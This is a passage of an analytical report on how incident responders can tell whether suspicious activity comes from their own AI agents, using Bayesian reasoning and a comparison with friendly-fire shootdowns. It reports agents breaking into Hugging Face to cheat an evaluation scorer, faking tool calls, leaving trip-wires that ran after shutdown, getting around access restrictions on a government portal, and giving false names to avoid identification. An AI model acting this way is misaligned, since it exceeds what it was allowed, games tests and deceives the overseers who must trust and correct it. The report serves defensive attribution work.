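In the slow cases, by contrast, large numbers of agents were running without anyone watching each one, and the harm fell on someone other than the operator. There are too few incidents to tell which factor matters more. The ROME case suggests that lack of supervision is enough to cause confusion, because the trouble was on Alibaba's own servers and its developers still first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder.

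### The cases compared

The table adds the Hugging Face intrusion for comparison.

| Incident | Who noticed first | First suspicion | What identified the agent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, published December 2025 | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Misconfiguration or outside intruder | Alert times matched with training records | Not published |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Unknown outside attacker | Credentials, a storage account and a server name known to both companies | About 9 days |
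| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April 2026 | Anthropic | None | Search of 141,006 runs | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January 2026 | Anthropic | None | Transcripts assembled for METR | 6 to 8 months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Anthropic | Spam | Anthropic's internal review | 72 days |
| Google's three incidents, May 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | At most about 3 months |
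| Meta's model in an outside service, disclosed August 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The company itself | None | The founder knew which agent was at work | None |
| Meta's internal forum, March 2026 | Meta's staff | None | The post was labelled as a bot's | None |

People are known to have suspected an outside attacker in only two of the nine rows. In the three rows about Anthropic, nobody suspected anyone because nobody knew there was anything to explain. Without an alert, even a responder who is good at telling agents from intruders could not have shortened those delays.

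The nine rows also represent fewer than nine independent cases. Four come from tests that Irregular ran, and Irregular attributed Meta's incident to the fault that Anthropic had already described. One faulty test environment may therefore account for much of the apparent pattern across the industry.

Nearly all the operators are AI developers, which are unusually well placed to review what their agents did earlier. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts because it had kept them. An ordinary business that uses agents for invoices or customer service may keep far fewer records, and might have none left to search after six months.

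The companies also largely chose what to publish. Google disclosed its incidents only after a reporter called. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OpenAI as saying AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misbehaviour of this kind. That may be changing. According to the headline of Slashdot's October item, the White House now requires AI companies to report security incidents. Until such reports accumulate, the public record will over-represent cases that were embarrassing enough to leak or that a company was willing to admit.

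The table cannot show how often responders mistake their own agents for intruders. Most incidents that someone recognised within a minute are not interesting enough to publish. Also, a mistake can appear in the table only after someone has corrected it. If a company blamed an outsider for its own agent's actions and never found out, the incident would still be recorded as an ordinary break-in.

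## Which evidence shows that the actor is your own agent?

The responder who finds an unknown process reading the company's passwords at 2:40 a.m. can run several checks to find out whether it belongs to one of the company's own agents. The table lists them roughly from fastest to slowest. Pausing the agents comes last because it interferes with the activity under investigation. The times are estimates and assume that the company already has what the third column lists.

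| Clue | Time to check | Needed in advance | How it can mislead | Could an adversary imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity coincides with own agent runs | Minutes | A central record of every run, with accurate clocks | Agents that run all day coincide with everything | Yes, by working when the agents do |
| The credential belongs to an agent | Minutes | A separate credential for each agent | Agents share credentials or use ones they find | Yes, by stealing it |
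| The hostname or network address is the company's | Minutes inside the company, days outside it | A list of machines and outgoing addresses | Agents may work through strangers' machines | Yes, from a machine it has taken over |
| Transcripts or tool logs contain the action | Minutes to search, days to read | Stored logs that agents cannot alter | Logs have gaps and sometimes false entries | Only with access to the logs |
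| The apparent goal fits an agent's task | Hours | A list of current tasks | Many intruders want the same data | Yes, by taking similar data |
| The style of the commands fits | Hours to days | Samples from the company's own agents | Outsiders use the same models | Yes, by using the same model and software |
| Activity stops when own agents pause | Minutes to days | A way to pause every agent | Activity may stop by chance or continue without the agent | Yes, by going quiet |

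### What a match in time is worth

The quickest check is to compare the time of the activity with the record of when the company's agents were running. Alibaba's developers recognised ROME through repeated matches of this kind. How much a match should change a responder's mind depends on how often it would happen by chance, and Bayes' rule gives the exact amount. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the actor is an own agent ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

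The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 makes it more likely that the actor is your own agent, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before checking the run records, the responder puts the odds that the actor is one of the company's own agents at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The company's agents run for about a fifth of the day, so a burst of activity by anyone else has a 20% chance of falling within a recorded run. For a burst by one of the company's agents, the chance is 95% rather than 100% because clocks drift and some runs go unrecorded. Each burst that matches a recorded run therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75, and three independent matches multiply them by about 107.

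| Independent matches | Odds of an own agent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4.75 to 9 | 35% |
| 2 | 22.6 to 9 | 71% |
| 3 | 107 to 9 | 92% |

A burst outside every recorded run shifts the odds even more than a match does. Its probability is 0.05 if the actor is your own agent and 0.80 if it is not, so it divides the odds that the actor is yours by 16. If a fourth burst fell outside every run, the probability that the actor is yours would drop from 92% to 43%, so a responder who notes only the matches will badly overestimate it.

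The result also depends on the starting probability. If that were 1%, the same three matches would raise it to only 52%. A company can estimate the starting probability from its past incidents and from what its agents are doing that week. For OpenAI during its July tests, it should have been far above 10%.

If the company's agents run all day, the timing of a burst doesn't help identify who caused it. Every burst will fall inside a run, whether or not an agent caused it, so both probabilities are 1 and the responder's estimate stays at 10% even after a hundred matches. The company then needs finer records, like those at Alibaba, that show which agent was using a tool at a given second.

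Matches are also weaker evidence if they are not independent. Three alerts from a single ten-minute burst count as one match, so the probability that the actor is your own agent is 35%, not 92%. Matches from separate bursts can also be dependent, for example if your agents run at night and the intruder also prefers to work at night. If an outsider's first match raises the probability of each later match from 0.20 to 0.60, three matches multiply the odds by about 12, which gives 57%. An adversary who can see the company's schedule could reduce that probability to close to the starting 10%.

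Even a sound 92% estimate that the agent is yours doesn't show whether an outsider has hijacked it, because a hijacked agent matches the run records just as well as one that strayed on its own.

### Credentials, names and addresses

Looking up a credential's owner takes a minute, but shared accounts and borrowed tokens often make the answer ambiguous, as Goli points out in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (2026). If only one agent should hold the credential, the actor is either that agent or someone who stole its key. Intruders often use stolen credentials, so this evidence raises the odds that the actor is your agent by less than one might expect.

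Finding a victim's credential among your own agent's files is much stronger evidence. This is partly how OpenAI made its link to Hugging Face. An outsider could fake this evidence only by planting the credential there or leaving it where the agent would pick it up.

How useful a network address is as evidence depends on where you observe it. During a test at the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff contained the incident within an hour, according to Goli. They could see which of their machines was sending the data, but the recipient would have seen only a Tor address. The names that software gives for itself are no more reliable to the recipient. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, note that automated visitors to websites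 easily change both their addresses and the browser name they report.

Responders can also look for traffic to a model provider, the company that runs an AI model and sells access to it. An agent has to call its model at each step, so it must connect to the provider unless the model runs locally. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems outside human control. The specialists had more confidence in this traffic than in any other lead. The content is encrypted, but *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper can recognise an agent from its traffic pattern alone.

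In the 2:40 example, the responder could check whether the server contacts a provider each time the process acts, then compare those times with the usage records of the company's account. If the times match to the second, the process is very probably running on that account, though an intruder with a stolen key would produce the same match.

### Transcripts and tool logs

A responder can quickly check whether the actor is their own agent by searching their agents' transcripts, without reading them in full. The search term should be something that an agent could have learned from the affected system and hardly anywhere else, such as the unusual name of a secret. If that name appears in the output of a command run by one of the responder's agents, that agent almost certainly read it. OpenAI used a simple text search for the name of the message board to select 1,196 transcripts for Wijk and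 colleagues.

Understanding the transcripts took far longer. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). The three investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing on them and relied on AI agents. They sometimes caught the agents' errors only later.

A failed search of the transcripts is weaker evidence than a successful one. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' environments had erased it, and none gave the times of individual actions. About 7% also contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another, so a responder who searched for the real command might have missed it. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents were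 trying to fool the test's scorer, not a responder.

Operating system and network logs are harder for an agent to alter. Sophos records which program started which, and in one case could trace the command that decrypted browser data back to the coding agent Claude Code. On the company's own server, the responder might learn from such a record within a minute that an agent started the suspicious process, but not who started the agent.

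Logs can also help distinguish a hijacked agent from one that strayed on its own. *AgentTracer* (2026) presents a tool that works backwards through an agent's log to find where hidden instructions entered. On 100 attacks, it found the right place 94% of the time, more often than any of seven other methods. The attacks averaged only four tool calls each, while the Hugging Face intrusion involved thousands of actions. All 100 cases were attacks, so the test did not measure how often the tool would blame hidden instructions when there were none.

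### What the actor seems to want

The specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered constant, machine-paced activity a weak clue because anyone can imitate it. They gave more weight to an actor doing far more than a task requires, or using highly sophisticated methods for a trivial objective. When the paper was published in June 2026, there was no confirmed incident to test this on. The Hugging Face intrusion a month later fitted these signs well, since hundreds of agents broke into a company to pass a test.

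Hugging Face later inferred the agents' goal from what they had looked for. In the account Schneier quotes, the company calls the intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" by stealing the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the answers, but their reasoning showed concern that the scorer would reject them. Hugging Face correctly linked the intrusion to the evaluation but was somewhat wrong about its purpose. It also published this explanation after OpenAI had come forward, when the goal was much easier to infer.

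The actor's apparent goal helps identify it only if the goal is unusual, as it was at Hugging Face. Passwords are useful to almost any intruder, so the activity in the 2:40 example suggests your own agent only if someone had given an agent a task that might require passwords.

### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

A responder can't reliably tell who issued commands from how they look. A Sophos rule more than five years old detects a formatting style that attackers used to disguise commands, but coding agents now trigger it by formatting harmless commands in much the same way. Researchers have instead trained classifiers to recognise either the model or its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions.

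*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a real intrusion. The researchers built decoy services containing attractive credentials and let agents attack them. To get the credentials, an agent had to state which model it was and write short texts, such as a note explaining a planned change. The researchers tested 15 models on seven attack tasks, each worded five ways. Few of the models were leading commercial ones, because most of those refuse to attack.

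On the two decoys that collected both stated names and writing style, the method identified the right model in 90 to 92% of runs. It succeeded mostly because the agents were candid about their identity. The names they stated were enough on their own in 84 to 90% of runs across three decoys. Writing style alone identified the model in 36 to 54% of runs, compared with about 7% for a random guess. The combined result stayed within one percentage point when the researchers tested on a harness or task left out of the training data.

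An adversary can easily remove the first kind of evidence. When researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs. A classifier still identified the right model from its style in 77%, but the test was favourable. It covered only six models and one task, and the classifier had already seen every model and harness involved.

Pasquini and colleagues identified the harness separately, from behavior such as how long it waits for a slow reply and which passwords it hides from the model. They were right in 92% of runs across four harnesses, and three of the six failures were sessions of only four to six requests. They also report that Ediga and Chattopadhyay identified the model family in 98% of sessions from typed commands alone, although that test used only seven models and one scenario.

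Identification becomes much less accurate when the agent is less familiar. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, and recorded their clicks, scrolling and pauses. The best-recognised model had an F1 score of 0.96, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false matches. A classifier trained on one harness and tested on another performed close to chance. Training on both harnesses raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

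The classifier had even more trouble with models missing from its training data. The researchers measured how often it rated a session by an unknown model as less familiar than a session by a known one, where 0.5 is chance. Most models scored above 0.60 and the best reached 0.84, but one scored 0.38, which means the classifier tended to mistake it for a known model. Hugging Face would have faced this problem in July, because nobody outside OpenAI had samples of its internal model's behaviour.

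Speed is less of an obstacle because a busy agent produces 100 events quickly. Average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.72 after 100 and 0.75 for complete sessions. Random delays between actions made the classifier less accurate until the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions.

Studies of web agents report higher figures for easier problems. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) told six agents apart from one another, from people and from older automated crawlers with 100% accuracy, on a website they had built for the purpose. F1 passed 0.60 after three requests. Three of the agents ran on the same model, so the classifier was recognising the software around the model. Fayolle and colleagues could also distinguish six web agents, and found that attempts at disguise often made an agent easier to detect. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb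 (2026) examined 33,580 proposed code changes to tell five coding agents apart. This approach could help where agents work under their developers' accounts, as in the 2:40 example.

Some methods give the agent special tasks. *AgentTrace* (2026) tests an agent with prepared probes, and *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) uses coding tasks that make the agent handle failures and conflicting requirements. A responder cannot set tasks for an intruder, but a company can use these methods before an incident to collect samples from its own agents.

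All of this research identifies a model or a harness, and an outsider can use the same ones. If a quarter of outside agents run on the company's model, a match from even a perfect classifier multiplies the odds that the actor is the company's own agent by no more than 4, which raises a 10% probability to 31%. Finding a different model is more informative. If the company uses only one model and the classifier is right 90% of the time, a result that names another model divides the odds by nearly 8, which lowers the same 10% to between 1 and 2%. That conclusion fails if employees run agents the company does not know about.

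*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer builds into its agent's sequence of actions so that it can recognise them later. If all the developer's customers shared the same watermark, it would not identify the operator, just as recognising the model does not. Each customer would need a different one.

### What a model provider could find in its own logs

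The model provider often has evidence that the victim and the responder lack. It receives each request under a customer's account at a known time. The request usually includes the results of the agent's last action, because the model uses them to choose the next one. If the provider keeps the text, its logs may therefore contain the victim's server names, file names and even stolen credentials. The agents encrypted instructions before sending them to Hugging Face's systems, but those logs would probably show the instructions unencrypted, as the model wrote them.

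A victim could give the provider a distinctive name and a time, and the provider could search for the account involved. Anthropic's review of 481 million transcripts suggests that the volume of data is manageable. Bollinger and colleagues count providers' internal logs among the most revealing evidence, but note that outsiders cannot see them.

Even a successful search of a provider's logs may not identify the operator. Gao and colleagues point out that agents reach users through resellers, who may rebrand them or substitute a cheaper model, so the account could belong to a reseller. A search that finds nothing rules out only that provider, and only for the period its logs cover. If the intruder runs a freely available model on its own machines, there is no provider to ask.

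Somebody also has to check the records. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that was researching government spending on medicines when it got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. This happened on 18 June 2026, but the agency responsible, Services Australia, didn't hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI probably had records of the agent's requests for at least part of that time.

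### Pausing the agents

If the company pauses its own agents and the activity stops, that is evidence that the activity was theirs. The evidence is stronger if the activity had been steady. As an illustration, suppose the actor has a 10% chance of being the company's own agent, and that the pause would stop such an agent's activity with probability 0.9. If the process has read secrets without a break for hours, an outsider might happen to stop in the same minute with probability 0.01. A stop then raises the odds 90-fold, and the 10% becomes 91%. If the activity comes in bursts and an outsider would be quiet in half of all hours, an hour's silence raises the 10% only to 17%.

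Attacks can also slow down without a responder's intervention. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face had reached the end of their runs, and the attack had produced little that helped them fool the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, activity dropped considerably without anyone at OpenAI pausing the agents. An outsider's attack could weaken in the same way just as a responder pauses the company's agents. An intruder who notices the pause can also go quiet on purpose.

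Activity that continues after the pause may still come from the company's own agents. An agent may have scheduled a job to run later. Some of OpenAI's agents set automated trip-wires that sent information to the message board after the agents had stopped. An agent may also have started a program on somebody else's machine, where the pause has no effect, or left keys that other agents can use.

The company may also fail to pause everything. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with its family of internal research models by 23 July, but it then found another version with little traffic and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI does not link that version to any harm, but a responder who assumed during those six days that every such agent had stopped would have been wrong.

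Pausing the company's agents several times at irregular intervals makes coincidence less likely. If the activity stops and resumes each time, few explanations remain other than that it comes from one of those agents. But each repetition means restarting an agent that may be doing damage. Pausing one group of agents at a time can show which group is responsible, though the others keep working in the meantime. Neither method can distinguish a hijacked agent from one that strayed, because both stop when the company pauses them.

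Shutting down a process can destroy the evidence that would show whether it is your own agent. Doing so erases the process's memory, which may include its instructions and the keys it was using, and many systems delete an agent's temporary environment as soon as its run ends. The responder should freeze the process where possible and copy its memory and files before shutting anything down.

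## Why have armed forces shot down their own aircraft?

In the best-documented cases of friendly fire, someone on the same side knew, or could have found out, that the aircraft was friendly, but the people who fired did not know. Official investigators have reconstructed several of these cases almost minute by minute, including what the crews saw and which identification checks failed. No outside investigator has yet examined responders' decisions in such detail for an incident involving autonomous agents.

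### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

In 1991 the United States and its allies banned Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying allied officers and Kurdish representatives through this no-fly zone when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. An Air Force board investigated for six weeks. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed the board's work and interviewed more than 160 people for its report *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

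The fighters' job that morning was to check that the zone was clear before other aircraft entered, so their pilots did not expect to find friendly aircraft there. The day's flight schedule listed the helicopters, but with "as required" in place of flying times.

When the F-15s' radar picked up two slow-moving contacts, the pilots sent IFF challenges and got no steady reply. IFF has several modes, each with its own codes, and in one of them the Black Hawks were using a code meant for flights outside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely did the same, and nobody had told them it was wrong. The president of the Air Force board blamed this code for the missing reply in that mode. GAO disagreed because, on some of the settings the lead pilot described, the fighter should have displayed a reply whatever the code. Nobody has established why it didn't. That day, the lead pilot also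 reported a friendly reply in the encrypted mode, the most trustworthy one. Nine days later he testified that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to a system fault.

The pilots also had to identify the helicopters by sight. Each pilot flew past once, the lead looking for three to four seconds and his wingman for two to three, at speeds and distances that made them unlikely to see any markings. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted on wings, where Iraq's Hind helicopters carry weapons, and the lead pilot took them for Hinds. He saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. He told GAO that he assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman did not say that he had been unable to identify them.

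The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that watches and directs other aircraft, could have corrected the fighter pilots. They knew the Black Hawks had flown into the zone. Their equipment began receiving friendly IFF replies from the helicopters about seven minutes before the shootdown, at first intermittently and then continuously for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. The fighter pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS, but nobody there mentioned the helicopters. The helicopter crews heard none of this because they were on a different radio frequency.

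The pilots had plenty of time. The mission director said the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters left the zone. The rules required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to a command officer aboard the AWACS, which officials said was meant to slow things down, but the pilots did not do so. The task force's commander suspected they were in a hurry because two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later. The two groups of pilots were rivals, and F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous shootdown by a fighter.

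GAO thought it hard to predict whether reporting to the command officer would have saved the helicopters. That caution seems right, because the pilots had already spoken to the AWACS crew twice and no one had connected their contacts with the Black Hawks.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the organisational researcher Scott Snook attributes the shootdown to "practical drift", in which each unit gradually departs from the written procedures in ways that suit its own work, and nobody notices until the units depend on one another. The Black Hawk pilots' habit of keeping one code fits this explanation well, as does a remark by the Air Force board's legal adviser that calling the command officer "may not have been common practice" among F-15 pilots.

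The Air Force investigated 14 officers over the shootdown. Only one stood trial, and the court-martial acquitted him. Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders had begun adding the helicopters' flying times to the daily schedule.

### Patriot and the two aircraft of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

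At 23:48 UTC on 22 March, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings, reports that the battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and the self-defence rules allowed them to fire.

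Patriot's software generated the symbol. It classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and they were broad enough to fit a Tornado starting its descent. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms.

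The Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power, a fault that did not always trigger a cockpit warning. It had passed a check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any challenge during the mission. There was a procedure for aircraft returning without IFF, but a crew who thought theirs was working had no reason to follow it. The missile battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board called this a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would presumably not have responded in that mode either.

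The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This left them with a poor picture of what else was flying. The board thought that with a better picture, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even though its IFF was not working.

The two governments reached different conclusions. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, including those rules, and Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause.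 The British explanation is more convincing, because if a crew can follow every rule and still kill two allies, another crew with the same software and the same minute to decide could do so too.

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). Much less is public about his death. The main official source is a short summary of a report on Patriot by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. The board kept the full report classified. The summary doesn't name White, but Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies his death as one of the incidents the summary covers.

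According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot crews fired at one aircraft classified as an anti-radiation missile and at another classified as a ballistic missile. The first was the Tornado, so the second was presumably the F/A-18. The summary does not include how long the crew that fired at White's F/A-18 had to decide, or the result of any IFF challenge.

The board's report describes weaknesses in the whole system. The encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Data did not pass reliably between Patriot, AWACS and the navy's air-defence ships. A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

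### What a ratio of 4,000 to 1 means

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days, and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. That is about 4,600 flights per missile, though the Board gives the ratio as 4,000 to 1. It also says batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The total would be about 2.5 million if each of the 60 batteries saw every flight once. But few flights can have passed all 60, so this figure does not count actual observations.

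With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very small error rate can make them a large share of a system's targets. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. Its other known targets were nine missiles, so friendly aircraft made up 18% of the total. If it had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets in a month, and nearly a third of its targets would have been friendly.

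The ratio also shows how little a missing IFF reply proves. Suppose, for illustration, that a missile never replies and a friendly aircraft fails to reply once in 50 challenges. By Bayes' rule, a missing reply then multiplies the odds that the object is a missile by 50. If those odds start at 1 to 4,556, they rise to about 1 to 91, so the object is still friendly about 99 times out of 100. To reach even odds, the remaining evidence, mainly the flight path, would have to be about 91 times as likely from a missile as from a silent friendly aircraft. Flight-path criteria that also fit an aircraft landing near the battery are unlikely to be that selective.

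This calculation uses an average for the whole month. Just after an Iraqi launch, a missile was much more likely than usual, and a crew would have been right to take a new track more seriously. But the average probably overstates the chance that a track was an anti-radiation missile, because all nine enemy missiles in the count were ballistic and the Defense Science Board's summary does not record any Iraqi anti-radiation missiles.

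The automation was justified because a crew under heavy missile attack has no time to debate each target, and Patriot dealt successfully with eight of the nine missiles and probably with the ninth. But the crews were working among many friendly aircraft, with software and training suited to a sky full of enemies. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which they can use well only if they have information the software lacks.

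### USS Gettysburg and the losses of 2026

Late on 21 December 2024, UTC, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected just before the missile reached it. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, adds that the ship targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

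Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the ships that night with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The cruiser's crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed and mistook the approaching jets for more cruise missiles. The jets appeared on the ship's system as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

The IFF equipment should have identified the aircraft as friendly, but it was not working properly, and the sailors on watch did not know this, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It had broken down repeatedly in the weeks before, sometimes leaving out-of-date information on the display, and reports of the failures had not properly reached senior officers. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter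 land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

People outside the cruiser saw the mistake almost at once. At 23:25 the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that was supposedly a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The cruiser fired its two missiles within about a minute of each other, and the battle watch captain did not order it to cease fire for almost five minutes.

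Investigators called the cruiser captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also found that the crew had relied too much on the ship's technology and had failed to voice concerns. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy stressed a lack of joint training and cohesion. The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

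The Navy replaced the commanding officer in January 2025. The investigators had good reason to blame him, because the ship had enough information to show that firing was wrong. But replacing him could not fix the faults in the weapon system. Officials later told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting those faults since the incident, and that the IFF problem affected other warships too.

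Two more incidents followed in 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on the night of 1 March, US time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) covers unconfirmed reports that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles. Such a mistake would be hard to explain because both types of aircraft carry IFF.

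On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary finding is that another US aircraft targeted the jet by mistake (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It is unclear whether anything hit the jet. The Pentagon has since announced that it is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*). CENTCOM's first statements on the two incidents do not explain how the identification failed.

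### How "unknown" became "hostile"

The cases with published investigations differ greatly in their technology and in how much time the crew had, but in each one the crew treated a lack of proof that an aircraft was friendly as a reason to think it was hostile.

| Case | What made the unknown aircraft hostile | Time to decide | Who could have corrected the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | A brief look at their shape, in a zone closed to Iraqi aircraft | Enough to leave, refuel and return | The AWACS crew |
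| Tornado, March 2003 | A missile-like flight path, no IFF reply and a self-defence rule | About a minute | Battalion headquarters, with a better link |
| F/A-18, April 2003 | Probably its classification as a ballistic missile | Not public | Not public |
| Super Hornets, 2024 | An approach during an attack, when the crew thought all friends had landed | Unclear | The carrier's staff and the jets' crews |

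The Tornado is the clearest example of a written rule doing this. The software could classify the aircraft as an Iraqi weapon based on a generic flight path and no friendly identification signal alone, and that classification was enough for the crew to fire in self-defence. Over Iraq in 1994 and in the Red Sea in 2024, an assumption about who could be there played a similar part.

A crew under attack cannot always wait for proof of hostility, because by then the missile may have arrived. But a rule that lets them fire without that proof requires friendly aircraft to show that they are friendly, and it fails whenever one cannot. In these cases, the friendly crews mostly did not know they were failing to identify themselves. The Tornado's crew thought their IFF was on, and the Black Hawk pilots did not know that their code was wrong. The Gettysburg's own equipment for identifying aircraft was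 broken. After the loss of the Tornado, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority just after take-off.

A company would adopt the same rule if it treated every process without a valid agent identity as an intruder. Its own agents with expired keys or missing records would then look like attackers, and responders would need to know how common such agents were before concluding anything from a missing identity.

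### How far the comparison with agents goes

The closest parallel is that another unit often had the missing information. The AWACS crew's equipment showed the helicopters' friendly replies while the fighters were preparing to fire. Similarly, OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the message board that another team had seen. The military units had a common commander, and all but the helicopters shared a radio channel. Hugging Face and OpenAI had neither, so a correction was harder to pass on.

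Patriot's automated classification criteria marked a landing Tornado as a threat, much as rules for detecting password theft flag harmless coding agents. Tighter criteria would have helped the Tornado, but they are riskier in a company, where an intruder may hold a stolen agent key.

Real enemies are rare in both settings. In Fishbein's data, about one AI-related alert in 4,900 came from a real attack, while Patriot faced one enemy missile for every 4,600 friendly flights. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because Fishbein counted alerts and the Defense Science Board counted everything that flew. Most of the targets that Patriot fired at really were missiles, and its crews learned to trust the system. Security analysts, who see thousands of false alarms for each attack, learn to distrust theirs. A tired analyst is therefore more likely to dismiss a real intruder than to mistake a friendly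 agent for an enemy, as the Patriot crew did with a friendly aircraft.

Time pressure is the weakest similarity between these shootdowns and an incident involving agents. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and could not take back a missile. A responder can usually suspend a process and restart it later, so a wrong guess means lost work rather than lost lives. Most of the delay at OpenAI and Anthropic came before anyone had started looking. The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks may be a better warning for responders, because they acted as though they had to decide at once when they could have waited.

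The comparison does not hold after a correct identification. The aircraft in these cases were doing no harm, so once they were recognised there was no reason to shoot. A responder who recognises a stray agent may still have to stop it. OpenAI's responders did not stop the agent on 27 June 2026.

A stray agent is more like the friendly unit that was firing. Everyone on the AWACS knew the F-15s were friendly, and the command officer had the authority to call them off. He heard that they were going in for a visual identification, but he was still working out whether the Iraqis had set a trap, and he did not expect the pilots to act so quickly. A responder who knows that an agent is the company's own and wants to understand it before stopping it takes the same risk that it will act first, and the agent may be much faster than a fighter pilot.

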